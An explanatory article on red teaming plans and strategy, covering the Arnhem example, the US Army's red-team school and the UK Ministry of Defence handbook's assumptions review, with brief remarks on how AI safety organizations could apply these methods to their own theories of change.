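# Red Teaming of Plans and Strategy in Military and Government Practice, and Its Use by AI Safety Organizations

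## What it means to red team a plan

Red teaming a plan means having a group of people who did not write it, called a red team, look for reasons it would fail before anyone carries it out. Armed forces and government departments use the practice on campaign plans, policies and intelligence judgements, and companies have tried similar methods on corporate strategy. Related methods include red cells, devil's advocates and dialectical inquiry. Writers often use these names loosely, although participants do a different job in each.

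### The Arnhem plan, challenged four ways

In September 1944 the British 1st Airborne Division was to land several miles west of the Dutch town of Arnhem, cross the town, seize the road bridge over the Rhine and hold it until ground forces arrived from the south. Only a small part of the division reached the bridge, and German troops overwhelmed it before help came. The division's commander, Roy Urquhart, later admitted that the planners had thought too little about how a built-up area would slow his men. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses Arnhem as a teaching example and adds that the planners overlooked how quickly and fiercely the Germans would react, and the value of a nearby ferry and a stretch of high ground.

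Suppose that someone had challenged the plan in the days before the drop.

A red team would have been a few officers and specialists who had no part in making the plan. In an assumptions review, they would list the plan's stated and unstated assumptions, such as that battalions could get through the streets on schedule, that the Germans would be slow to organize, and that the bridge was the only crossing worth having. They would rate each one as supported, caveated or unsupported. They might also run a premortem, an exercise in which planners assume that the plan has already failed and explain why. Their findings would go to the sponsor, the senior person who commissions a red team, sets its question and has to be ready to act on the answer.

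A red cell would instead have played the German commander. Its members would have considered which troops could reach the paratroopers landing to the west, and where to send them. They might have blocked the roads into town and reinforced the bridge by evening. The Ministry of Defence advises keeping a red cell apart from its own side's planners, so that it does not act on knowledge the enemy would lack. The cell gives the planners a set of likely enemy moves, and the planners still have to work out how those moves would affect the plan.

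Devil's advocacy needs only one person. A staff officer takes on the job of arguing that the drop will fail because the landing zones are too far out, there are too many streets, and surprise will be gone by the time anyone sees the bridge. The officer does not have to offer another plan.

Dialectical inquiry requires a second plan. The Open University's *Difference and challenge in teams* describes a process in which the planners list their key assumptions, and a second group finds a plausible opposite to each and builds a counterplan on those opposites. A counterplan that assumes the Germans will react within hours and the streets will be slow might land troops beside the bridge and accept heavier losses during the descent, or it might take the ferry and the high ground first. Both groups then argue their cases before a review group that includes the senior manager. Afterwards everyone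 pools the assumptions, discards the bad ones, devises simple tests where two assumptions still compete, and writes a new plan. The Open University says the new plan is usually better than either original, but the only evidence it gives is the inventors' own consulting work.

### The official definitions

The Ministry of Defence defines red teaming as "the independent application of a range of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques" to help someone make a better-informed decision or produce something more robust. It defines a red team as one formed to put an organization's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions through "rigorous analysis and challenge", and a red cell as one whose main purpose is to adopt the viewpoint, or even the persona, of an adversary or key stakeholder. Including stakeholders makes the idea usable outside war, since a red cell can also play a regulator,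 a minister or a rival firm.

NATO calls its version of red teaming alternative analysis, which NATO (2017) describes as "the deliberate application of independent, critical thought and alternative perspective to improve decision-making". "Independent" means free from other people's influence or control over what one thinks, and an "alternative perspective" comes from looking at the problem through another mindset, culture or set of values. The Ministry of Defence regards the NATO approach as largely an offshoot of its own earlier guide, while NATO credits business and intelligence analysis. NATO's version is also broader. It includes mind mapping, brainstorming and other aids to ordinary staff work, so much of it doesn't involve challenging a plan. Canada's defence department repeats NATO's definition in the Defence Stories article *Alternative Analysis* (2024), and the UK Resilience Academy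 has passed the British one on to its readers.

Both definitions rely on independence, but the Ministry of Defence accepts that separate red teams take time to set up and use people whom a stretched organization cannot spare. Its 2021 edition therefore emphasizes a "red team mindset", in which planners routinely apply quick red-teaming techniques to their own work. This takes less time and fewer people, and is probably better than nothing, but it gives up the separation that distinguished a red team. The Ministry warns that playing devil's advocate against your own plan takes "some tricky mental gymnastics".

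### Plans, networks and AI models

Many people know red teaming only as a kind of computer security work. The Cyber Scheme (2026), a British body that certifies security testers, defines it as testing an organization's defences by mimicking an attack designed to evade detection. Clients often confuse this with penetration testing, which looks for exploitable weaknesses in a particular system. The Cyber Scheme complains that they then buy the wrong service, partly because they believe red teaming is the "better" of the two.

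AI developers have also borrowed the name, using it for interacting with a model to draw out incorrect or harmful behaviour. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object that this loses the original purpose, which was to question a proposal before anyone had built it. They would have a red team start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, which is close to reviewing a plan and unlike trying to trick a finished model into misbehaving.

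Red teaming a system and red teaming a plan produce different kinds of results. A tester who breaks into a network has demonstrated a weakness and can usually demonstrate it again. A red team that predicts a plan will fail has only an argument, though perhaps a very good one, because nobody can run the plan fifty times to check. A record of successful attacks on software or models is therefore weak evidence that reviewing strategy works. An AI company can also have a large and capable red team that tests its models even if nobody outside the leadership has ever reviewed its strategy.

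### Where the methods came from

The devil's advocate (*advocatus diaboli*) was a church official whose job was to argue against each candidate for sainthood, whether or not he thought the candidate unworthy. A Ministry of Defence handbook traces the post to Pope Sixtus V and gives the conventional date of 1587 for its introduction.

The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 that used blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US government, ran simulations in which a red side represented the Soviet Union and a blue side the United States. These games were precursors of the red cell more than of the red team, because the red players were there to act as an opponent would, not to assess anyone's plan. Formal units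 for challenging plans, and a US Army school to train people for them, came later.

Dialectical inquiry has a separate origin in management research. Richard Mason proposed it in 1969 in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*. He argued that a planning technique should expose the assumptions behind a plan, so that managers can reconsider them, and suggest new and more relevant ones. He thought existing techniques often did neither. A devil's advocate exposes assumptions but does not suggest new ones.

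### The problems it addresses

Large organizations have ordinary reasons for producing plans that nobody has properly attacked. NATO concedes that its staff processes push towards consensus, often at the expense of divergent views. One cause it lists is that fluent English speakers dominate international meetings, so an officer who needs longer to put a doubt into English may never voice it. Another is that teams that have worked together for months, or have already spent money on a project, find it easier to agree than to reopen the question.

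Rank makes this worse. Juniors hesitate to contradict seniors, and the Ministry of Defence observes that the juniors are often better informed. It cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to go on. Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s are closer to the case of a captain keeping quiet in a planning meeting. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after the rest of the panel, who were all working for him, had given a plainly wrong answer. Three quarters of his subjects went along with the panel at least once in twelve trials. That figure includes anyone who gave way even once, so it does not mean that most people conform most of the time. But unlike Asch's subjects, people discussing a military plan rarely have an obvious right answer to rely on, and others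 in the room have authority over them.

Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way pressure to agree in a close-knit group can suppress doubts and worsen decisions. He expected it in cohesive groups that faced an outside threat and had a leader who was not impartial. Its signs, he said, include self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity and a sense of invulnerability. The theory is famous, but the evidence for it is limited. Janis based it on his own reading of a few well-known decisions, mostly fiascos, whose outcomes he already knew. Later laboratory tests have given mixed results, and support is particularly weak for his idea that cohesiveness is the main cause. Asch's narrower finding, that some people will go along with a unanimous group against their own judgement, has better support, and the case for red teaming can rest on it without the rest of Janis's theory.

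Planners can also be overconfident without pressure from anyone. The builders of the Sydney Opera House expected to take four years and spend A$7 million, but they took fourteen years and spent A$102 million. NATO notes that experts are especially prone to overconfidence. Outsiders have less invested in a plan's success, but they may not judge its chances more accurately, and they can be overconfident too.

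### Plans without an enemy

For most organizations outside the military, the plan to red team is a theory of change, an account of the steps by which their work is supposed to produce the result they want. For example, a hypothetical AI safety group that writes tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models might have this theory of change: the group builds a good test, AI companies run it before they release a model, an alarming result leads a company to delay the release or add safeguards, and so less harm reaches the public.

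Every step in that chain can fail on its own, and the first, where the group's expertise lies, may be the least doubtful. A red team would ask for evidence that companies delay a release after a bad result. A red cell might play a company whose competitor launches next week. A devil's advocate would argue that the test will mostly reassure people about models that pass it. In a dialectical inquiry, a second group might assume that companies will ignore inconvenient results, and draw up a plan to write the tests for regulators instead. Somebody has to write the chain down before any of these methods can be applied to it, but none of them requires an adversary in the military sense.

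### What could count as evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether red teaming works. Military and government doctrine records what institutions tell their people to do, and often why, but does not show that doing it helps. Case reports describe what particular red teams did. Inquiries, interviews and surveys collect what people remember or believe about how others responded to a challenge.

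Experiments come closest to a direct test, because researchers can give the same problem to people with and without a critic. These experiments compare devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with two simpler approaches. In the expert approach, decision-makers receive one expert recommendation and no critique. In the consensus approach, a group discusses freely and seeks agreement, with no one assigned to oppose. Other experiments test whether the critic must believe the objections. Macmillan, in a textbook treatment, allows a devil's advocate to raise objections "even when they are not sincerely held", whereas authentic dissent comes from someone who believes what they argue.

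Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies since Mason's. The case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favoured devil's advocacy. The studies also differed in their participants, who were mostly practising managers in the field studies and mostly students in the experiments.

Outside the laboratory, all of this evidence is hard to interpret, because when someone changes or drops a plan after criticism, nobody can see what the original plan would have done. If a red team had persuaded the 1st Airborne's planners to land beside the bridge, and the landing had succeeded, nobody could say for certain that the original plan would have failed. Disasters, by contrast, can make red teaming look more useful than it would have been, because we already know what went wrong. Eighty years later it is easy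 to pick out the streets and the ferry, but a red team in 1944 might have spent its time on the weather. The same problem affects the Ministry of Defence's discussion of the Chilcot Inquiry, which in 2016 found Britain's planning for the Iraq war "wholly inadequate". The Ministry sees "a strong argument" that red teaming could have produced a better analysis, and it may be right, but nobody can test this. Experiments avoid the problem by running one task many times, but the task has to be small enough to fit in a laboratory.

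## The US Army's red-team school and what it taught

The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, trained officers to work as red teamers on commanders' staffs. Gregory Fontenot was its director when the first class graduated. Despite its name, UFMCS was a small Army school, and in its last years it had a little over twenty staff and a budget of $2.5 million.

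### Founding and first classes

The school grew out of the Army's difficulties in Iraq and Afghanistan. Bryce Hoffman, a civilian who took its main course in 2015 and now sells red-team training, describes its origins in Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020). He writes that a Pentagon lessons-learned team concluded that the military had failed to challenge its own assumptions, tended to ignore evidence and viewpoints that did not fit, and had grown arrogant from past success. The school's undated brochure, UFMCS's *Red Teaming*, attributes its founding to the recommendations of an intelligence task force under the Army's chief of staff. In his 2005 article *Seeing Red*, Fontenot argued that because the enemy kept adapting, a template of enemy behaviour that had served a staff well could later mislead it. According to a 2010 summary of the article, he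 also saw the school as the answer to a complaint from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, that nobody agreed on what a red team was.

The Army founded its red-team school in 2005, though accounts of the date differ. The best evidence is a local newspaper story from the time, *Army pilot program graduates students* (Richmeier, 2006), which reported that the Army had established the school the year before and that its pilot course began in January 2006. The school's own handbook also gives 2005. Hoffman and Coffee or Die Magazine give 2004, which may refer to the planning. The U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) gives 2006, probably because teaching began that year. Hoffman also claims that the school's name was a cover to hide its purpose from America's adversaries. If so, the purpose was public by May 2006, when the newspaper explained it.

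Eighteen people finished the pilot course. They came from the Army, Navy, Marines, Texas Army National Guard and the Army's civilian workforce, with one from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had no lectures, and its instructors called themselves seminar facilitators. One session brought in a panel of FBI, police and intelligence officials and a former terrorist.

By July 2009 the school had 228 graduates, according to UFMCS's *Red Team Overview Brief* (2009). Future red-team leaders took an 18-week course, or a nine-week "stop-gap" version if their units were about to deploy to Iraq or Afghanistan. Other team members took a six-week course. There was also a two-week course on the basics of critical thinking, which instructors usually travelled to units to teach. Hoffman's classmates in 2015 were an Air Force intelligence officer and eleven Army officers, mostly majors who had served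 several combat tours. Their instructor, Kevin Benson, had planned the invasion of Iraq. Over three months the class read Clausewitz alongside the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, and practised techniques including devil's advocacy and the premortem.

Some graduates joined red teams at headquarters of several sizes. The school's 2009 design had two red teamers at a brigade, three at a division and four or five at higher headquarters. Other graduates took jobs outside these teams. Susan Craig, from the first class, became an analyst at Pacific Command's intelligence centre. According to *Red Team U. creates critical thinkers* (2007), she wrote that students had to examine their "most closely held beliefs and assumptions".

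### The four pillars

UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook* lists the four pillars of the school's curriculum as applied critical thinking, fostering cultural empathy, self-awareness and reflection, and groupthink mitigation.

Applied critical thinking was the part of the school's teaching closest to reviewing plans. Students learned to take arguments apart, look for assumptions, generate alternatives and test analogies. If someone claimed that Iraq would be the next Vietnam, students would list how the two wars were alike or different and rate how much each point mattered. In the school's worked example, the length of the wars is a moderately relevant similarity, and the difference between Buddhist and Confucian influence in Vietnam and Arab and Islamic influence in Iraq is highly relevant. The exercise requires the person who offered the analogy to say which parts of it they are relying on.

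Cultural empathy means working out why other people act as they do, including people whose conduct one finds abhorrent. The school devised an exercise for this called Four Ways of Seeing. A group takes two parties, X and Y, and fills in a grid of four boxes with how X sees itself, how X sees Y, how Y sees X and how Y sees itself. It then looks for points of agreement, opposition and misunderstanding. For example, a staff that sees a foreign formation moving towards it would ask how the move looks to the people making it. UFMCS warned that the grid needs thorough research. Without it, a group will fill the boxes with guesses about foreigners. UFMCS also warned that a real situation seldom has only two parties.

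Self-awareness was the subject least directly related to plans. Students kept daily journals and studied their own temperaments, using a commercial scheme that describes personality in four colour-coded types. The school reasoned that people who don't know their own leanings will carry them into their judgements. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether keeping a journal makes anyone better at criticising a plan.

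Groupthink mitigation deals with how these individuals behave as a group. The school took the term from Janis, but its remedies target the influence of rank and the pressure to match other people's answers, which Asch had demonstrated. The school had people write down their thoughts before anyone spoke, let them do so anonymously, and gave slower thinkers more time. When the group spoke, members could go in order of rank, starting with the most junior.

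### Methods for hearing from juniors

One of the school's methods, 5 Will Get You 25, is for staffs whose members won't criticize a plan in front of their superiors. Suppose ten officers are asked, "What is the biggest threat to this strategy?" Each writes one answer on a card, in as few words as possible. A facilitator collects the cards, shuffles them and deals one to each person, who reads it and writes a score from 1 to 5 on the back. The officers then pass the cards on with the scores facing down, and repeat this until each card has five scores, for a maximum total of 25. Each officer must decide on a score before looking at the earlier ones, and nobody may score the same card twice. The facilitator calls out totals from 25 downwards, writes the top three to five answers on a board and opens the discussion.

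Anonymity protects a captain who disagrees with a colonel, and it stops the colonel's answer from gaining weight because of who wrote it. It does less for someone who is right when everyone else is wrong. If only the logistics officer knows that the fuel will not arrive in time, one colleague might give the card a 5 while four others give it a 1. The card then scores 9 and never reaches the board. Its subject may also reveal who wrote it, since a small staff has only one logistics officer. A facilitator could reduce the first problem by reading out cards with widely spread scores as well as those with high totals.

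In 1-2-4-Whole Group, each person considers a question alone, for a few minutes or overnight, and writes down an answer. They discuss it with one partner for about ten minutes. Each pair then joins another, and the four compare ideas and look for biases and missing information before the whole group meets. The method is meant to keep confident talkers from settling the matter while quieter people are still thinking, as happens in ordinary meetings. A shy officer has to explain a doubt to only one person at first, and by the time the full group meets, three people may understand it, though they may also have talked the officer out of it.

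In the school's own variation, each group sends one member as an emissary to another group after the discussion in fours. The emissary explains how their group sees the problem, what options it is considering and where it is stuck, then reports the response back. This addresses a different fault, which is that a team working alone starts to treat its own reading of the problem as the only one.

Facilitators used the methods in sequence. The *Red Teaming ALU Guide* (2014) outlines a session on adding more critical thinking to the curriculum at the Army Logistics University (ALU). Participants were to brainstorm the obstacles, discuss in pairs and fours why they mattered, and identify what they could change without new money or policy. They would then compare how leaders and faculty saw the issue, and finish with a second-chance meeting at which they scored one another's anonymous answers.

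The school adapted the card exercise and 1-2-4-Whole Group from *The Surprising Power of Liberating Structures*, a book of group methods. Any organization could run them in an afternoon, but they draw out only knowledge that somebody in the room already has. If everyone there helped write the plan and shares its mistaken assumption, anonymity won't reveal it.

### On a commander's staff

The 2009 briefing placed the red team on the special staff, working for the commander or the chief of staff, so it would not answer to the planners or intelligence officers whose work it would criticize. UFMCS called the red team an "in house skeptic" and expected it to improve plans as well as find fault with them.

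*Risking critique* (Armed Forces Journal, 2007) is an early account of red teaming from a unit bound for Iraq. Its authors are Allen Batschelet, chief of staff of the 4th Infantry Division, and Barry Hafer and Mike Runey, members of the division's red team. Less than two months after returning from Baghdad, the division's leaders decided they wanted a red team for their next tour. Three months before going back, they set up a team of three officers with help from the Texas Army National Guard. The Army did not plan to add such teams to divisions' official structures until 2009 or later.

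The team's job was to review the division's key products and decisions, and to bring senior leaders the likely views of enemies, allies and other Iraqis. The Army's standard planning process did not explicitly require a critical review, so the team was not guaranteed a chance to see a plan. Planning in a crisis left even less room for review. The team therefore did much of its work in meetings, working groups and briefings while the staff was still writing its orders. John Nelson (2009), one of the school's first graduates, described a similar role in Iraq, where a red teamer had to consider how the Iraqi people or government would see a situation, as well as how the enemy would.

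Planners did not always welcome this. Batschelet and his colleagues wrote that red teaming activates a staff's "antibodies", especially before the critics have earned its trust. Criticism could look like disloyalty, and it took time the staff did not have. They advised red teams to deliver criticism early enough for planners to use it, and commanders to say in advance how and when they would hear it. They also reported that the division's commanders and staffs had accepted the idea. But two of the three authors were red teamers and the other helped run the staff. They were also writing as the new tour began, so they could not yet give an example of a plan the team had changed in Baghdad.

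A red team could also present its arguments in writing. Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams* describes an imaginary Arctic Command in which two analysts write papers on how an adversary sees itself and might respond to American actions. Senior leaders can request these papers, which the author expects to be speculative and often controversial.

Brendan Mulvaney, who directed the red team of the Marine Corps commandant, thought the Army put too much of its red-teaming effort into explaining foreign cultures. In Armed Forces Journal's *Don’t box in the red team* (2012), he pointed out that a red team usually had fewer than a dozen members, nearly all military generalists, who could not become experts on a region. He expected intelligence staffs to eventually learn the same tools and take the work back. He wanted red teams to examine their own side, including whether the staff's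 organization and meetings served the commander at all. If planners refused to spend resources on a promising alternative, he thought the red team should work through the heads of the staff sections and the chief of staff to bring it to the commander. Mulvaney had served with the red team at Army headquarters until the Army closed it in 2011, so he had seen how insecure these teams' position was.

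### Closure, and what is left

In October 2020 the school's director, Mark French, told Hoffman that the Army would stop funding it on 1 October 2021 and spend its $2.5 million on "other priorities". French said that the Army and the rest of the Defense Department would lose the ability to train red teamers. He and his colleagues had run out of ways to get the decision reconsidered.

The Army gave no reason beyond those other priorities. It was also closing its Asymmetric Warfare Group and Rapid Equipping Force at the time, and it said those closures would shift people and money towards threats from Russia and China. The same reasoning may have applied to the school.

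Hoffman called the decision unfortunate. He blamed it partly on the Trump administration's use of Pentagon money for a border wall, and more broadly on the administration's dislike of critical thinking. He knew the school well, but he also had a commercial interest in the subject, and his article ends with an invitation to a paid boot camp. He conceded that the Army's courses were too long for some commands, and said his firm had given several of them faster training. Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, a former Special Forces officer, told Coffee or Die Magazine that the closure was "shortsighted". He mainly worried that the Army would forget how to fight small wars, as he thought it had after Vietnam. Losing that knowledge is different from losing the ability to challenge a plan, which matters as much in a war with China as in a small war. The school's emphasis on foreign cultures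 may have made it easier to cut once the Army's attention left Iraq and Afghanistan.

Some later accounts, including Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar's *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, say the school ended in 2020. The decision became public that year, but French's date for the end of funding is more precise. Oren's *Maximize Your Returns* (2026) also gives October 2021, but it takes the date from Hoffman's article and so does not confirm it independently. The date of the last class remains uncertain.

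According to Lex Oren, an Army Reserve lieutenant colonel, the military still teaches red teaming for certain cyber operations and within Special Operations Command, but officers elsewhere in the Army do not get it in their professional education. In September 2024 the Army's personnel system still listed 235 positions for people with a red-team qualification, across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. Red teams also have tasks under the Army's 2022 planning manual, chiefly when a staff war-games its draft plans, although Oren found only ten mentions of red teaming in more than 400 pages. The Army no longer has a regular school to train red teamers. Oren wants it to reopen one and to put trained people in units as small as battalions.

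The handbook went through nine versions, some titled *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*. It also has readers outside the Army. Pendleton and colleagues recommend two of its exercises to companies deciding whether to build an AI product.

### Whether it changed decisions

The school claimed that its approach had ["proven effective in units and organizations from brigades to the Joint Staff"], but gave no figures with that claim. The school reported 228 graduates in its 2009 briefing, and it used feedback from its first class to improve the course. Neither the graduate count nor the feedback shows whether commanders with red teams made better decisions than those without.

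Its supporters have mostly argued from history. In the Army monograph *Red Teaming*, Longbine (2008) credits the approach for William Slim's success in Burma in 1945 and T. E. Lawrence's in the Arab Revolt, and contrasts them with modern failures. Oren cites the deception before the Normandy landings and, on the word of a retired general, the 1989 invasion of Panama. All of these successes came before the school existed, so while they may show that it helps to understand an enemy, they don't show that an 18-week course teaches officers to do so or that commanders then listen to them.

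Because headquarters acquired red teams at different times, the Army could have learned more by giving the same planning exercise to staffs that had one and staffs still waiting, and asking outside judges to score the plans without knowing which staffs had red teams. TRADOC G2, the intelligence staff that oversaw the school, gave its goal as being "better prepared and less surprised". A simpler way to check this would have been for a red team to write down its warnings before each operation, note which ones the planners acted on, and record afterwards what had surprised everyone anyway.

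## The UK Ministry of Defence handbook, step by step

The UK Ministry of Defence has published three editions of its guidance on red teaming. The earlier editions explained how to use a separate red team. The current one still covers that but mainly teaches people to apply red teaming techniques to their own work.

### Three editions

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, which publishes the Ministry's doctrine, released the first edition of its red teaming guide in 2010. The *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019), from CART, a red-teaming centre at the University at Albany in New York State, lists the title as *A Guide to Red Teaming*. A second edition followed in January 2013, and the *Red Teaming Handbook* replaced it in June 2021.

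The 2021 edition is still current. On 2 April 2026 it was the only document on the Ministry of Defence's red teaming page on gov.uk. The Ministry temporarily replaced it with a notice in 2021 but had restored it by 20 October that year, and has not updated the page since. In April 2026 the UK Resilience Academy was still recommending the handbook to all government departments.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021), the handbook's first part is for anyone who has to solve problems or make decisions, and the second is for organizations considering a formal red team. The first group is much larger, which helps explain the change of emphasis. The Ministry's stated reasons are the need for speed and a shortage of staff, so the handbook has ten quick techniques that planners can use every day. It also has longer procedures for complex problems. These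 can take several hours, and the Ministry still thinks a separate team should carry them out if possible.

After 2021, the Ministry's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge still did extensive wargaming and red teaming so that independent people could test strategies before anyone carried them out, according to Modern Civil Service's *Wargaming and red teaming* (2023). The "red team mindset" is probably most useful for the many smaller plans that such an office would never see.

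### What planners lose by criticizing their own work

The Ministry lists four advantages of an external red team. Its members have nothing invested in the plan, do not share the planners' biases, come to the problem fresh, and may know things the planners do not. Someone reviewing their own plan has none of these advantages. The Ministry overstates outsiders' neutrality by calling them "truly objective". An officer from a rival service might be eager to find fault, although that officer's biases will at least differ from the planners'.

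The handbook's chapter on decisions gives more reasons to doubt self-criticism. People value an idea more once they regard it as theirs, and more still if they built it themselves, so they find it hard to give up. One of the quick techniques, structured self-critique, has planners question their evidence, information gaps, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and alternative explanations. The Ministry admits that this is "only as good as the honesty with which it is conducted". Even honest planners may fail, because they can't question assumptions they haven't noticed making.

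Self-criticism does have advantages. Planners can do it while the plan is still a rough draft and easy to change, they know the details, and they are less likely to resent the critic. It makes sense as a first check before a red team sees the plan. But the Ministry reserves its quick techniques for decisions under time pressure and its longer ones for complex problems, and some urgent decisions are also very important. A commander with six hours to approve an attack would get the weaker review when a mistake would do the most harm. In that case, it might be better to find one capable outsider for an hour than to rely on the planners alone.

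### Setting up a separate team

A formal red team starts with a sponsor, who sets what the Ministry calls the "exam question", decides how widely the team may look and gives it any authority it needs. The choice of question matters because a sponsor who asks only whether the Arnhem landing zones are firm enough for gliders may never hear that they are too far from the bridge. The sponsor must also be ready to act on the findings and encourage the rest of the organization to tolerate criticism.

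A red team cannot change a plan itself, so it relies on the sponsor to act on its findings. The Ministry's handbook has no rule requiring sponsors to act on the findings, or to reply to them in writing or by a particular date, so a sponsor who dislikes a report can ignore it. An organization borrowing the process could easily add such a rule.

The Ministry would ideally form a new team for each project or plan. The US Army's red-team school preferred to place its graduates on a commander's staff, where they could work on one plan after another. The Ministry does not explain its preference. A team formed for one job can include people who know the subject, and its members are less likely to become part of the staff they are criticizing. But the team has to earn the planners' trust from scratch, and its members may have returned to their usual jobs before anyone finds out whether their warnings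 were right.

The team should combine experienced specialists, who can examine the technical parts of the plan, with intelligent, analytical people who do not know the subject and may question things that specialists take for granted. If the plan is to build a hospital, an engineer might find that the foundations are inadequate, while an outsider might ask why the hospital has to be on that site.

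The Ministry says that a team can have two to twenty members but works best with four to eight, ideally six. It expects too little variety of thought in a team of fewer than four, and says that with more than eight, discussions become hard to run and each person contributes less. The Ministry cites no research for these numbers, gives the same ones for an ordinary brainstorming session, and adds that there are no hard and fast rules, so an organization that can find only three good people can still form a team.

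The leader has a long list of duties:

- advising the sponsor on how to use the team, and keeping up a good relationship with them
- choosing the members and the techniques
- making sure the team gets the information it needs
- running group exercises where necessary
- checking the quality of the work, and usually presenting it

The red team leader needs enough standing that hostile planners cannot simply dismiss the team. Within the team, the leader should give direction without doing the members' thinking for them.

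The team can deliver a written report, a briefing to the sponsor, or both. The people who wrote the plan will probably see the findings too, so the Ministry wants the criticism to be fair, constructive and about the work rather than the people behind it. It also warns the team against holding back hard truths. With a written report, somebody can return a year later and compare the warnings with what happened, an advantage the handbook leaves out.

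### The drawbacks the Ministry admits

Planners may resent and mistrust a red team. A poorly managed team may be insensitive, and one whose members were carelessly chosen may look unqualified. Another drawback is that red teaming takes time and staff. The Ministry also warns that an "uninformed or unscrupulous end user" may use a red team selectively to do "hatchet jobs".

An honest red team can still be used for a hatchet job. A senior official who wants to cancel a rival's programme can commission a red team to review it and leave their own alone. Every plan has faults, so the team will find some, and each of its criticisms may be correct. The process is unfair because only the rival's programme was reviewed. One safeguard would be to select plans by a fixed rule, such as reviewing everything above a certain cost, but the handbook doesn't suggest such a rule. The Ministry asks red teamers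 to be humble and courteous, which may reduce resentment but will not prevent this misuse.

### The assumptions review

The assumptions review is probably the handbook's most useful procedure for an organization without a military staff, since it needs only a written plan and a few people willing to question it. The reviewers start with an existing plan or estimate. If there isn't one, they describe in writing the present situation, what caused it and how the proposed solutions might turn out. They highlight the stated assumptions, then look for unstated ones. The Ministry suggests watching for phrases such as "typically", "generally", "experience has shown" and "would have to be".

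For each assumption, the reviewers ask eight questions:

1. How confident are we in it?
2. What evidence supports that level of confidence?
3. Could it have been true in the past but not in this case?
4. Is it time sensitive?
5. Under what circumstances might it be invalid, and could those happen?
6. What is the impact if it is invalid?
7. What would have to change in the plan if it is wrong?
8. Are there new issues to consider?

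They then rate the assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. A supported assumption has proved valid and needs no particular attention. A caveated one needs further investigation or monitoring, depending on the caveat. Someone has to re-examine an unsupported assumption thoroughly and adjust the plan to reduce the harm if it is false.

The quick version for planners, the assumptions check, has only two questions: how valid is the assumption, and what is the impact if it is invalid? A planner can answer "very" to the first and move on, which is harder in the full review because it requires evidence.

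For an example, imagine a government department that pays a winter heating grant to 400,000 pensioners and wants to stop using paper forms. Its plan reads:

> The paper form will close on 1 October, when the new website opens. We assume that nine in ten applicants can use the internet. The rest typically have a relative who can help, and libraries would have to help anyone else. Experience has shown that putting a form online halves the time it takes to process, so thirty caseworkers will move to other duties in September.

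The reviewers might begin with the claim about processing time. The planners are very confident in it, because the department put its parking-permit form online three years ago and processing time fell by half. But most permit applicants were of working age, and pensioners applying for the grant will have to upload proof of income. The permit office also took a year to achieve that reduction, whereas most people apply for the grant in October and November. If many of them send incomplete forms, caseworkers will have to phone them, and thirty caseworkers will have left by then. Some grants would then arrive after the coldest weather. The department could keep all thirty until January. It also has to consider a new issue, who will answer the telephone when applicants cannot use the website. The reviewers rate the assumption as caveated and go on to the others.

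| Assumption | What the reviewers find | Rating | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten applicants can use the internet | A survey of last year's applicants found 91 per cent | Supported | None |
| The rest have a relative who can help | Nobody has asked them | Unsupported | Keep the paper form for one more winter |
| Libraries will help anyone else | Local councils run the libraries and have not agreed | Unsupported | Negotiate with councils and pay for extra staff hours |
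| Processing time will halve | True of parking permits, after a year | Caveated | Keep the thirty caseworkers until January |
| The website will work on 1 October | On schedule, but nobody has tested it under heavy use | Caveated | Test it in August, and delay closing the paper form if it fails |

The last assumption is easy to miss because the planners wrote "when the new website opens" as a fact, without any of the Ministry's telltale phrases. Reviewers are more likely to find it if they also use argument mapping, another of the handbook's longer procedures. They write each conclusion, deduction and assumption on a separate slip of paper, then work backwards from the final conclusion to see what each step depends on. Closing the paper form depends on having a working replacement, so someone should ask how the planners know they will have one.

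The three ratings also record only how well the evidence supports an assumption, not how much the plan depends on it. The department has good evidence that about nine in ten applicants can use the internet, so the reviewers can rate that assumption "supported" and move on. But if the true figure is 85 per cent, another 20,000 people will need help. The sixth question covers impact, and reviewers would do well to write the answer next to the rating. They also need to agree on how much evidence is enough, because the Ministry sets no threshold. If the planners had rated their own work, they might well have called the parking-permit example "supported".

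### Stakeholders and outside events

Stakeholder mapping identifies the people and organizations that could affect a plan or be affected by it. The team lists perhaps twenty or thirty of them and judges how strongly each would support or oppose the plan. It then plots them on a chart of support against importance, which the Ministry defines as the power to help or hinder. Finally, the team shortlists the important supporters and opponents.

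For each one, the team fills in the same four-box grid that the US Army school taught as Four Ways of Seeing. In the heating-grant plan, the department may see the councils as partners with plenty of helpful librarians, while the councils may see the department as constantly giving them work without paying for it. The team finishes by writing down whom it wants to win over, what concern it has to address and how it will do so. In this example, the department might get the councils to help by paying for extra library hours in October and November.

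This procedure is useful for carrying out a plan, but it has a serious weakness as a way to challenge one. Pensioners without the internet are the people most likely to lose the grant, but they have little power to stop the change, so they would fall into the corner of the chart that the Ministry describes as not critical. The procedure also treats opposition mainly as something to overcome, although the councils might oppose the plan because it is bad. A red team using the map should therefore keep the people most affected by the plan on the shortlist, and ask whether the plan's opponents are right before working out how to persuade them.

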